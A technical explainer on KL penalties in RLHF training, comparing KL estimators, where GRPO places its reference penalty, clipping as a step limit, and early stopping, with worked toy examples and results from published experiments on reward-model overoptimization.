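By default, TRL estimates objective/kl from plain log-ratios, so the estimate for an individual sample can be negative. But a persistently negative average suggests that the samples don't come from the distribution TRL uses to compute log-probabilities. For policy/approxkl_avg, TRL uses half the squared log-ratio, which is never negative.

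Hugging Face advises that val/ratio should stay near 1. A value far from 1 indicates a problem, but a value near 1 is weak evidence that the update was small, because the ratio's expected value over the old policy's samples is exactly 1 however far the new policy has moved. This holds as long as the old policy gives some probability to every output the new policy can produce. The ratio's variance is more informative about the size of the update.

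Measurements from the reproduction of Ziegler and colleagues' code illustrate this. Hugging Face compared two versions of Adam, a standard optimizer, that differ in where they place a small stabilizing constant. These are the figures after two epochs of training:

| Measurement | Original version of Adam | PyTorch's version |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 1.005 | 1.011 |
| Variance of the ratio | 0.0008 | 0.0054 |
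| Smallest and largest ratio | 0.74 and 1.23 | 0.40 and 1.81 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| KL from the old policy, per token | 0.0004 | 0.0024 |

The average ratio barely changed, while its variance rose sevenfold and the KL sixfold. The clip range was 0.2 in both cases, so clipping didn't prevent the optimizer from having a large effect on the size of the update. The larger steps also affected total drift. In one run with a larger model on the sentiment task, using PyTorch's version of the optimizer, the KL from the reference spiked to 17.5 nats, although the controller's target was 6.

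Other libraries use similar names. In RLinf's *Training Metrics*, train/actor/approx_kl is the KL between the old and new policies, and train/actor/clip_fraction is the share of clipped updates. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* includes the settings use_kl_in_reward and use_kl_loss. Both are for the reference penalty and differ only in where the program applies it, so neither controls the step limit.

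A training program can log the KL to the reference model even when the KL penalty is off. Lambert presents a training run of a 7-billion-parameter model with β set to zero, in which the program logged the KL throughout. The KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million responses.

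## Does it matter whether the reference penalty sits in the reward or in the loss?

The placement matters because the penalty needs a different formula in the loss than in the reward. With the right formula, training can reach the anchored optimum with either placement. The most common formula for the loss penalizes the KL in the opposite direction, which moves the optimum.

PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, popularized putting it in the loss, the quantity that gradient steps reduce. GRPO has no value model. Instead, it samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms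 for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO applies PPO's clipped objective to these advantages, then subtracts β times an estimate of the KL to the reference as a separate term for each token.

### Three estimates of one KL

John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, compared three ways to estimate a KL from samples in a 2020 blog post:

k1 = log( π / π_ref )

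k2 = ½ · ( log( π / π_ref ) )²

k3 = π_ref / π − 1 + log( π / π_ref )

Here are their values for the toy policy (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), whose true KL from the reference is 0.164 nats:

| Estimator | If the sample is A | If it is B | If it is C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.336 | 0.182 | 1.386 | 0.164 | 0.651 |
| k2 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.961 | 0.225 | 0.368 |
| k3 | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.636 | 0.164 | 0.237 |

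k1 is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is too high. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This extra term averages zero over the policy's own samples, so k3 is also right on average, and here it varies much less than k1.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO's designers justified their choice of k3 by these properties, but adds that k3's low noise isn't guaranteed. Liu and colleagues estimated the KL of a narrow bell curve from a wide one in four runs of 10,000 samples each. The standard deviation of k1 was about 0.7 in every run, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 27. The noise comes from the ratio π_ref/π, which becomes huge for samples that the policy has made very rare.

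A more serious problem is that training uses the penalty's gradient, and a good estimate of the KL's value can have the wrong gradient.

### The gradients

Let g(y) = ∇log π(y), the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's log-probability of response y fastest. The average of g(y) over the policy's own responses is zero, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the parameters are.

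Changing the policy changes the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes how often each response occurs, and it changes the value of k for each response:

∇E[k] = E[k·g] + E[∇k].

Putting k in the reward gives only the first term of the gradient, because the program treats k as a fixed number. Putting it in the loss gives only the second, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling step. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that putting k1 or k3 in both places recovers the full gradient.

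For k1, the second term is the average of g, which is zero. The first term is therefore the whole gradient:

∇KL(π, π_ref) = E[k1·g].

Any implementation of the reference penalty should reproduce this gradient. The table shows the gradient each choice produces when we sample from the current policy and treat each response as a single action.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
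| k1 | Gradient of KL(π, π_ref): correct | Zero on average |
| k2 | Gradient of neither KL | Gradient of KL(π, π_ref): correct |
| k3 | Gradient of KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π_ref, π) | Gradient of KL(π_ref, π) |

**With k1 in the loss**, the reference probability drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the trained network. The remaining gradient is g, which averages to zero and so only adds noise.

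Putting k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, because ∇k2 = k1·g by the chain rule. Liu and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to putting k1 in the reward, and they recommend either one.

When k3 is in the loss, its gradient is (1 − π_ref/π)·g, where g is the gradient of log π. The first term, g, averages to zero over the policy's responses. In the second term, the ratio π_ref/π turns the average over the policy's responses into an average over the reference's, which leaves −E_ref[g]. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), because only the −log π term in that KL depends on the policy.

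If k3 is the penalty subtracted from the reward, a response that has become much rarer than under the reference is pushed to become rarer still, because k3 is large and positive there. k1 is negative there, so subtracting it gives the response a bonus. With k3, the matching objective contains +β·KL(π_ref, π), which grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference can produce approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum.

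When the policy is close to the reference, k3 in the loss gives almost the correct gradient, because its multiplier on g, 1 − π_ref/π, is the first-order approximation of the correct multiplier, log(π/π_ref). Further away, the two differ greatly. For a response whose probability has risen from one in a million to 63%, the correct multiplier is 13.4, while k3's is just under 1, its upper limit. For a token whose probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.001, the correct multiplier is −4.6 and k3's is −99.

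### A different optimum

With k3 in the loss, training on a single decision maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π_ref, π).

Adding a little probability to response y raises the average reward by r(y) per unit and lowers this KL by π_ref(y)/π(y) per unit. At the optimum, the total benefit has to be the same for every response, or moving probability between responses would still help:

r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ.

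Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case with β = 1, λ is 2.113 and the optimum is (0.331, 0.225, 0.444).

| β | Anchored optimum | Its average reward | Optimum with k3 in the loss | Its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.611, 0.304, 0.085) | 0.474 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0.500 |
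| 1 | (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | 0.811 | (0.331, 0.225, 0.444) | 1.113 |
| 0.5 | (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | 1.385 | (0.172, 0.121, 0.707) | 1.535 |
| 0.1 | (< 0.001, < 0.001, > 0.999) | 2.000 | (0.035, 0.025, 0.940) | 1.905 |

At β = 1, C is more than twice as likely as at the anchored optimum, and B is slightly below its reference probability of 0.25. The policy's KL(π, π_ref) is 0.698 nats instead of 0.252. The anchored optimum with the same KL of 0.698 nats, reached with a smaller β, has a reward of 1.156, so the higher reward under k3 doesn't mean that k3 gives a better compromise.

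At β = 0.1, the difference in reward reverses. Under the KL(π_ref, π) penalty, A and B keep a combined 6% of the probability, because dropping either one would make the penalty infinite. The anchored optimum puts almost no probability on A or B.

The reversed direction also gives weaker protection against reward hacking. For the hack whose probability rises from one in a million to 63%, KL(π_ref, π) is only about 1 nat if the probabilities of the other responses shrink in proportion, compared with 8 nats for KL(π, π_ref). KL(π_ref, π) would still be about 1 nat if the hack had started at one in a billion. The reversed penalty depends on how much the policy lowers the probability of the reference's usual responses, and hardly at all on how improbable the hack was under the reference.

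Shah and colleagues found signs of this difference in a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on math problems and measured at several checkpoints. KL(π_ref, π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, while the policy's entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. They caution that these measurements don't explain which version scores better on benchmarks.

A developer could also choose the reversed direction on purpose. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a loss like k3 for penalizing KL(π_ref, π) and k2 for KL(π, π_ref), both against a fixed reference.

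### Tokens and reward scaling

GRPO applies k3 to each token. Shah and colleagues show that this gives the gradient of KL(π_ref, π) at each position, averaged over beginnings that the trained model wrote. The altered optimum then has the same form at each position, except that the expected final reward after each token replaces r and each beginning has its own λ.

A token's penalty in the loss affects only the probability of that token, while a penalty in the reward also counts against the earlier tokens that led to it. Suppose the first word of a response determines whether the model continues in a style far from the reference model's. Penalties on the later tokens discourage that first word if they are in the reward, but affect only the later tokens if they are in the loss.

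This also limits the result for k2, because its proof treats the whole response as one action. Squaring the log-ratio of the whole response gives the correct gradient, but summing the squared log-ratios of the individual tokens leaves out the effect on earlier tokens.

The placement also changes how strong a penalty a given β produces. When PPO rescales advantages, it rescales the reward and the penalty together. GRPO divides only the reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in the original reward units the penalty has a strength of β times that standard deviation. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one that it gets right 99% of the time. The same β therefore produces a penalty about five times weaker on the second prompt, and a β from a GRPO run isn't directly comparable with one from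 PPO.

### How the step limit enters

Clipping does not apply to a penalty in the loss. In the earlier PPO example, clipping stopped the pull toward the reference once the probability of "Certainly" had fallen to 0.24. If the penalty were in the loss instead, the pull would continue below 0.24. The program also recomputes a penalty in the loss at every gradient step, so it reflects the token's current probability.

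The drawback is that nothing limits how far the penalty itself can move the policy in one update. This is a particular risk with k3, because it has large multipliers for rare tokens. At β = 0.1, a sampled token whose probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.001 gets an upward push of 9.9 from k3, compared with 0.46 from k1 in the reward. GRPO's advantages are typically about 1 in size, so a single rare token can outweigh the reward.

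After the first gradient step on a batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy. PPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the ratio w = π/π_old, but a separate penalty in the loss needs its own factor of w. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both point out that GRPO omits this factor.

Without that factor, k3 still pulls the policy toward the reference, because k3 is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. But the strength of the pull on each response depends on how often the old policy produced that response. This distortion is small while the ratios are close to 1 and grows as they move away.

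Putting k1 in the loss has worse consequences. Averaged over the old policy's samples, k1 equals a constant minus KL(π_old, π), so minimizing it pushes the policy away from the old policy, the opposite of what a step penalty does. The reference appears only in the constant, so it has no influence on the update.

Zhang and colleagues correct GRPO's penalty by using w·k3. If the gradient also passes through w, the product rule gives

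∇(w·k3) = w·k1·g,

which is the correct gradient of KL(π, π_ref), adjusted for the old samples. This one change therefore corrects both the sampling and the direction of the KL. If the program treats w as a constant, it corrects only the sampling. The distinction matters even on the first gradient step, where w equals 1 but its gradient isn't zero.

Liu and colleagues instead convert the loss into an equivalent penalty on the advantage, then apply both w and clipping. They also describe a version with a separate, clipped KL term, but its printed formula appears to contain a mistake. It subtracts PPO's minimum, where the minus sign requires a maximum. As printed, clipping removes the pull toward the reference when a token that is already too likely has become even more likely.

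### What the experiments found

Three studies tested these choices on language models, mostly with math problems and automatic answer checks.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, using fresh samples for every update. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value, as we would expect from an objective with no maximum. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at three of the four values for Llama and at some values for Qwen. When training stayed stable, Qwen's results resembled those of a run without a penalty.

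k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were both stable, but k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was:

| Model | Math tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A shorter comparison on Qwen at β = 0.1 also included runs with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss. Both outperformed k3 in the loss alone. This is good evidence that the gradient matters, because k3 did well once its gradient was correct.

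The ranking also held when the samples were out of date. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles with β = 0.005, using samples up to 20 updates old. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but not with the other two placements.

Liu and colleagues used GRPO with fresh samples and a much stronger penalty, β = 0.5, to train two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 problems. These are the average benchmark scores, in percent:

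| Penalty | 7B, math | 7B, general reasoning | 1.5B, math | 1.5B, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k1 in the loss again had little effect on math scores. It didn't keep the 7B model near the reference either, and late in training that model drifted further than the one with no penalty. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, but k3 scored slightly higher in all four columns. In this study, then, the formula with the wrong gradient did marginally better than the one with the right gradient, the opposite of what Shah and colleagues found.

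Part of the explanation may be that the same β restrains the policy by different amounts in different formulas. In the toy case, k3 in the loss earns more reward than the correct penalty at β = 0.5 and less at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues used a large β, and the percentages from Shah and colleagues come from a small one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues report similar results for Qwen at β = 0.3 and β = 1. Also, one study compared k3 with k2 in the loss, and the other compared it with k1 in the reward. A fairer test would tune β separately for each formula and compare scores at equal KL.

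Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models on 13,900 math problems and tested them on AIME, a US mathematics competition. With a context of 8,000 tokens, GRPO scored 37.5% on the 2024 problems and 33.5% on the 2025 problems at the end of training. Their best-performing family of methods scored 57% to 59% and 48% to 51%. Besides changing the KL term, these methods used a wider clip range, filtered out prompts that were too easy or too hard, and penalized overlong answers. DAPO, a competing method with no reference penalty, shared these three features and scored 54.4% and 44.7%, so the features may account for much of the gain over GRPO.

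The new methods also measure their KL from a periodically updated copy of the policy, so the penalty works more like a step limit than a reference penalty. Within that best-performing family, penalizing KL(π_old, π) scored higher than penalizing KL(π, π_old) on the 2024 problems (59.1% against 57.1%) but lower on the 2025 problems (48.3% against 50.7%).

None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. With automatic answer checks, which are harder to exploit, a weaker penalty often leads to better scores because it restricts learning less. In a code-reasoning test by Shah and colleagues, the run with no penalty did best. The benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about which formula protects best when the reward model has exploitable errors.

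## Can stopping early replace the reference penalty?

Stopping early can replace the reference penalty if the updates are exact. A run without the penalty then passes through the policies that are optimal under the penalty for successive values of β, so stopping at the right moment gives the same policy as training with the penalty. But the penalty also keeps the policy at that optimum as training continues, and in real training the two methods don't always produce equally good models.

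### The exact coincidence

Starting from π_ref, t exact steps of size η with no reference penalty give a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(ηt·r). The anchored optimum is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), so the two are the same policy when

β = 1/(ηt).

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this in a slightly different form in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If each of k rounds of training uses a KL penalty of weight β to the previous round's result, the last round ends at the optimum for a single penalty of weight β/k.

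If all prompts get the same number of steps, the match holds for every prompt at once. The early-stopped policy then has the highest average reward possible at its average KL from the reference.

Some methods penalize only divergence from the model that generated the samples. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) proposes one that needs no separate reference model and describes its basic step as one iteration of mirror descent. If such steps were exact and started from the reference, how close the final policy stayed to the reference would depend only on the step size and the length of the run.

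The coincidence assumes that the trained model is the first argument of the KL in the step penalty. TRPO and PPO put the old policy first, so a single large step lands off the curve. In the toy case, one step with η = 1 gives (0.33, 0.23, 0.44) instead of (0.40, 0.39, 0.21). Ten steps with η = 0.1 come much closer, at (0.39, 0.38, 0.23), because the two directions of the KL nearly agree for small moves.

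### Passing through and staying put

Suppose again that the reward model gives C a score of 2 but people would give it −1. This is what happens with η = 0.1 and no reference penalty:

| Updates | Same policy as the anchored optimum for | Reward model's score | True quality | KL to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 5 | β = 2 | 0.548 | 0.221 | 0.052 |
| 10 | β = 1 | 0.811 | 0.177 | 0.252 |
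| 15 | β = 0.67 | 1.108 | 0.041 | 0.623 |
| 20 | β = 0.5 | 1.385 | −0.167 | 1.106 |

A developer who stops after five updates gets a slight improvement. By the ninth update, the policy is worse than the reference, and the developer can't tell this from the reward model's score. With a reference penalty of β = 2, the policy would settle at the values in the second row, and further training would not make it worse.

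The early-stopped policy also depends on details of the run that don't affect the optimum under the reference penalty. For a fixed number of updates, doubling the step size has the same effect as halving β. If the policy could store its probabilities for each prompt separately, a prompt that appeared in 20 batches would end up with half the effective β of one that appeared in 10. With the penalty, both would approach the optimum for the same β.

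Mistakes in the reward model also last longer without the penalty. The policy's exponent is then the sum of all the rewards it has trained on, so if developers replace a faulty reward model halfway through, the faulty rewards keep their full weight. With the penalty, each later update divides that weight by 1 + βη.

A practical advantage of early stopping is that a developer can save checkpoints from a single run and choose among them afterwards, whereas comparing several values of β takes a separate run for each. But choosing a good checkpoint requires some measure of quality other than the reward model's score.

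### The trace of the starting policy

The starting policy can shape the result even if training never stops early. If the toy rewards are instead 0 for A and 1 for both B and C, every exact step multiplies the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, so B stays five times as likely as C while the probability of A approaches 0. The policy tends to (0, 0.833, 0.167), which is the reference restricted to the highest-reward responses and renormalized.

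Any policy that avoids A earns the maximum reward of 1, and this one is the closest of them to the reference, at a KL of 1.204 nats. Always answering B would give 1.386 nats, and always answering C about 3. The anchored optimum also tends to this closest policy as β approaches zero.

*RL's Razor* (2025) proves a version of this for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy nearest in KL to the starting policy, among the optimal policies the network can represent. The proof treats training as a series of projections, which ordinary gradient steps don't necessarily follow. For example, in the toy case with separate logits, the first gradient step raises B's logit five times as much as C's because B is five times as likely, so the ratio of B's probability to C's grows.

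This trace can't replace the penalty when the reward model makes mistakes, because it only affects how probability is split between responses with equal rewards. If C's reward were 1.01 instead of 1, C would overtake B after 161 exact steps with η = 1 and would eventually take all the probability. But a short run might end long before that, with the policy still much like the reference.

### Gao and colleagues' experiments

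Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known comparison of the penalty with early stopping in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring overoptimization with people would have required a great many human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labeled as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and held out the rest for validation. They then trained language models using a proxy's score as the reward, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

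The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π, π_ref),

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1, so a developer who knew both constants could work out the best KL at which to stop.

The KL at which the gold score peaks depends on the reward model. Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. The size of the policy mattered much less, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL threshold also doesn't carry over from one method to another. For a similar amount of optimization, PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one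 with the highest proxy score.

Most of the PPO runs used β = 0, but one set of experiments varied β, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Without a penalty, KL from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. With the stronger penalties, it leveled off. The exact formula predicts the quadratic growth if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The KL at the anchored optimum is then σ²/(2β²), and substituting β = 1/(ηt) gives (σηt)²/2.

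Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not improve the gold score. All the runs followed about the same curve of gold score against KL, and the penalized runs stopped at a lower KL. They therefore compared the penalty's effect on the gold score to early stopping. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings.

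The higher proxy score suggests that the exact mathematics doesn't fully describe these runs, since it gives penalized and unpenalized runs the same proxy score at the same KL. No policy can have a higher proxy score than the anchored optimum at the same KL, so the unpenalized runs must have fallen short of that optimum. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases the KL without improving either score. A penalty discourages such changes, which could explain the higher proxy score, but it doesn't explain why the gold score didn't rise too.

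They also pointed out that PPO's limit on each update greatly slows the growth of KL from the starting model. The gap between proxy and gold scores was smaller in runs without the explicit penalty, so the step limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty did, but they didn't know why. Their experiments can't resolve this, since every run used the same step limit and only β varied. In the exact mathematics, a step limit changes how soon the policy reaches a given KL, but not its score at that KL.

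### Do equal gold scores mean equal policies?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, reply that the penalized models must have learned a different policy, because they earned more proxy reward at the same KL. Different policies can have the same average true quality. If the true values of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −1, a policy that always answers A has the same average quality as one that answers B half the time and C half the time. The first policy's proxy score would be 0 and the second's would be 1.5.

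The difference between a KL penalty and early stopping matters to Hubinger and colleagues because they want to know whether a model trained with RLHF still works as a predictor of text, conditioned on the text earning a high reward. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account supports this view when training uses a KL penalty, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal result extends to early stopping or to PPO's step limit. It would extend to early stopping if each step were exact, because the stopped policy would also be the optimum for some KL penalty to the reference model, but PPO's steps aren't exact. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the choice between an explicit penalty and early stopping may make little difference in practice, as long as training restrains the KL somehow.

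### Later experiments

The closest retest, by Ackermann and colleagues, favors the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions, using reward models fitted to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the trained models' answers against a set of reference answers. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, so they compared early stopping alone with early stopping plus a penalty.

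| Win rate against the reference answers | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Early stopping and KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

Early stopping alone gained almost nothing on the two smaller models, even though the stopping rule used win rates rather than the reward model's score. This is good evidence that the penalty can lead training to a better policy than an unpenalized run reaches at any point.

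The result from Ackermann and colleagues doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared gold scores at equal KL. Ackermann and colleagues also searched for the best β at each size, which gave the penalized runs an extra setting to tune. And they used a variant of GRPO with a single update per batch, so clipping never took effect. If PPO's step limit does reduce overoptimization, as Gao and colleagues suspected, it would have protected their unpenalized runs but not those of Ackermann and colleagues.

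Ackermann and colleagues also tested this equivalence in practice, using a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. They trained it once with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, and once with β = 0.3 while replacing the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. In theory, five rounds at 0.3 end at the same policy as one long run at 0.06. The two runs reached similar proxy scores, but the one with the changing reference had a clearly higher gold score. Training methods that would produce the same policy with exact updates can therefore produce policies of different quality in practice. Both runs had a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether early stopping is worse than using one.

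Reaching a target proxy score is not a reliable signal to stop training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against proxies of three sizes. One method they tested held the proxy score near a chosen threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They also tried several strengths of KL penalty, which kept the gold score rising only near the starting model.

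A fixed KL threshold can stop training too early. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* reports that a policy can perform well at a large KL from the reference model if developers first retrain the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar responses.

With the ordinary reward model in that 2025 paper, the unpenalized policy also reached a large KL but performed badly. A KL threshold that stops training in time with one reward model could therefore stop it too soon with another.

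Training with a reference term still requires deciding when to stop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model and include the reference and β in their formulas. With a small β, 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their KL kept growing. A weaker penalty lets the policy settle further from the reference, and the policy can pass its best point before it settles.

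The right amount of drift also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and reweighted them by the exponential of the proxy score, without training any policies. This approximates both the optimal policies under the reference penalty and the exact early-stopped policies. In their theory, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it should rise by about 2.3 nats when the data increases tenfold. The best gold score grew with the square root of that logarithm, as the theory predicts, with a close fit for all three proxy sizes.

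## What happens when one of the two is removed?

Removing the step limit often does no harm in RLHF, because many runs take only a few gradient steps on each batch. With many steps per batch, training can collapse even with clipping. Removing the reference penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, although short runs can work without it. When a program can check the answers, developers often leave the penalty out, but they usually keep a step limit.

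### Training without clipping

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of PPO matter for language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, once with clipping and once without. The version without clipping earned slightly more reward, if anything. Across all their models and datasets, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch.

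The number of gradient steps per batch probably explains why this result differs from the robotics comparison by Schulman and colleagues, in which PPO without any step limit did very badly. Those runs took 320 steps on each batch, while Ahmadian and colleagues took two. Clipping cannot act at the first of those two steps, so if the 5% is an average over both, clipping affected at most about 10% of the loss at the second. With two small steps per batch, the policy stays close to the old policy with or without clipping.

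The robotics policies also began as random networks, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes well. Ahmadian and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of the probability on a single token at a typical position, and more than 90% on the top 16. They argue that such a model is much less prone to destructive updates. The clip also has less effect when probabilities are concentrated. At ε = 0.2, if a token's old probability is above 0.83, the ratio of its new probability to its old one can never reach the upper limit of 1.2, because the new probability cannot exceed 1.

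They then removed the probability ratio as well, which turns PPO into an ordinary policy-gradient method. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers. The simpler method won 70.4% of these comparisons on summaries, against 67.6% for PPO, and 52.3% on the Llama dialogues, against 32.0% for PPO. These gaps are weak evidence about clipping, because the simpler method also estimated advantages differently. The PPO baseline may have had other problems too, since its dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the simpler method.

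All these runs kept the reference penalty, at β = 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial because without it the model's text becomes less coherent. Their result therefore supports dropping the clip from a run with few steps per batch, but not dropping the reference penalty.

### Reusing each batch many times

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, also remove clipping, but they put another step limit in its place. For each token, their method maximizes

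w·advantage − |advantage|·(w − 1)² / (2ε),

where w is again the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. With an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability falls to half its initial strength at w = 1.1 and to zero at w = 1.2. Clipping also removes the incentive at 1.2, but there the gradient stays at zero beyond the limit. The quadratic penalty pulls the token back instead. At w = 1.5 the pull is 1.5 times as strong as the original push.

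The penalty has zero value and zero slope at w = 1, so Kuba and colleagues' convergence proof covers it.

Çağatan and colleagues compared the two limits by training Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 math problems with GRPO's advantages and no reference penalty. They varied how many times training reused each batch. With one gradient step per batch, the two methods are identical because w is 1 for every token. The table gives the percent accuracy of the instruction-tuned models on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

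| Uses of each batch | 1.5B, clipping | 1.5B, quadratic | 3B, clipping | 3B, quadratic | 7B, clipping | 7B, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.8 | 52.8 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 61.2 | 67.4 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 52.4 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 55.8 | 8.0 | 75.8 |

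At two or four uses, the choice of limit made little difference. At sixteen, every clipped run collapsed. The quadratic penalty did much better, but it also failed at sixteen uses when training started from the 7-billion-parameter base model instead, ending at 20.6%, compared with 72.2% at eight.

It also matters whether the extra gradient steps come from splitting a batch or reusing it. In further runs with the 3-billion-parameter base model, splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight parts, with one gradient step on each, didn't cause collapse by itself, but reusing the same responses about eight times did. Combining the two could make clipped training collapse with only four uses of each response. InstructGPT took the safer approach of eight gradient steps per batch with each response used once.

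In these further runs, Çağatan and colleagues measured similar KLs between consecutive policies under both limits. They conclude that the difference in stability comes from how each method restrains the update, not from clipping allowing larger steps. The clipped policies also lost entropy faster, so they had less variety left to learn from. β was zero in every run, so the results don't show whether a reference penalty would have prevented the collapses.

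Another ablation removed part of the step limit but kept the clip. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small policies from scratch using GRPO with clipping and an extra KL penalty toward the policy that had generated the samples. Without the extra penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its error rose during training. The paper describes the removal as β = 0, where β is the penalty's weight, but the experiment tested a step limit because there was no separate reference model and the comparison policy changed with each new batch. The result is further evidence that clipping alone may not be enough when training reuses its samples.

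### Removing the reference penalty when the reward is learned

InstructGPT's developers varied β and asked people to rate the resulting models. Ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at β = 0 and β = 2. With no penalty, the policy can exploit the reward model. If one response earns one more point of reward than another, the optimal policy under the penalty at β = 2 makes it only 1.65 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was under the reference model, so training can improve the model very little.

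The run at β = 0, which had no reference penalty, performed poorly even though PPO's clip limited each update and training mixed in gradients from ordinary text prediction.

The reference penalty could not replace the text-prediction gradients either. In a second sweep, the developers switched those gradients off for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised β as high as 2, a hundred times its usual value. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, and its reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, so it affects behavior on other kinds of text only indirectly, through the shared parameters.

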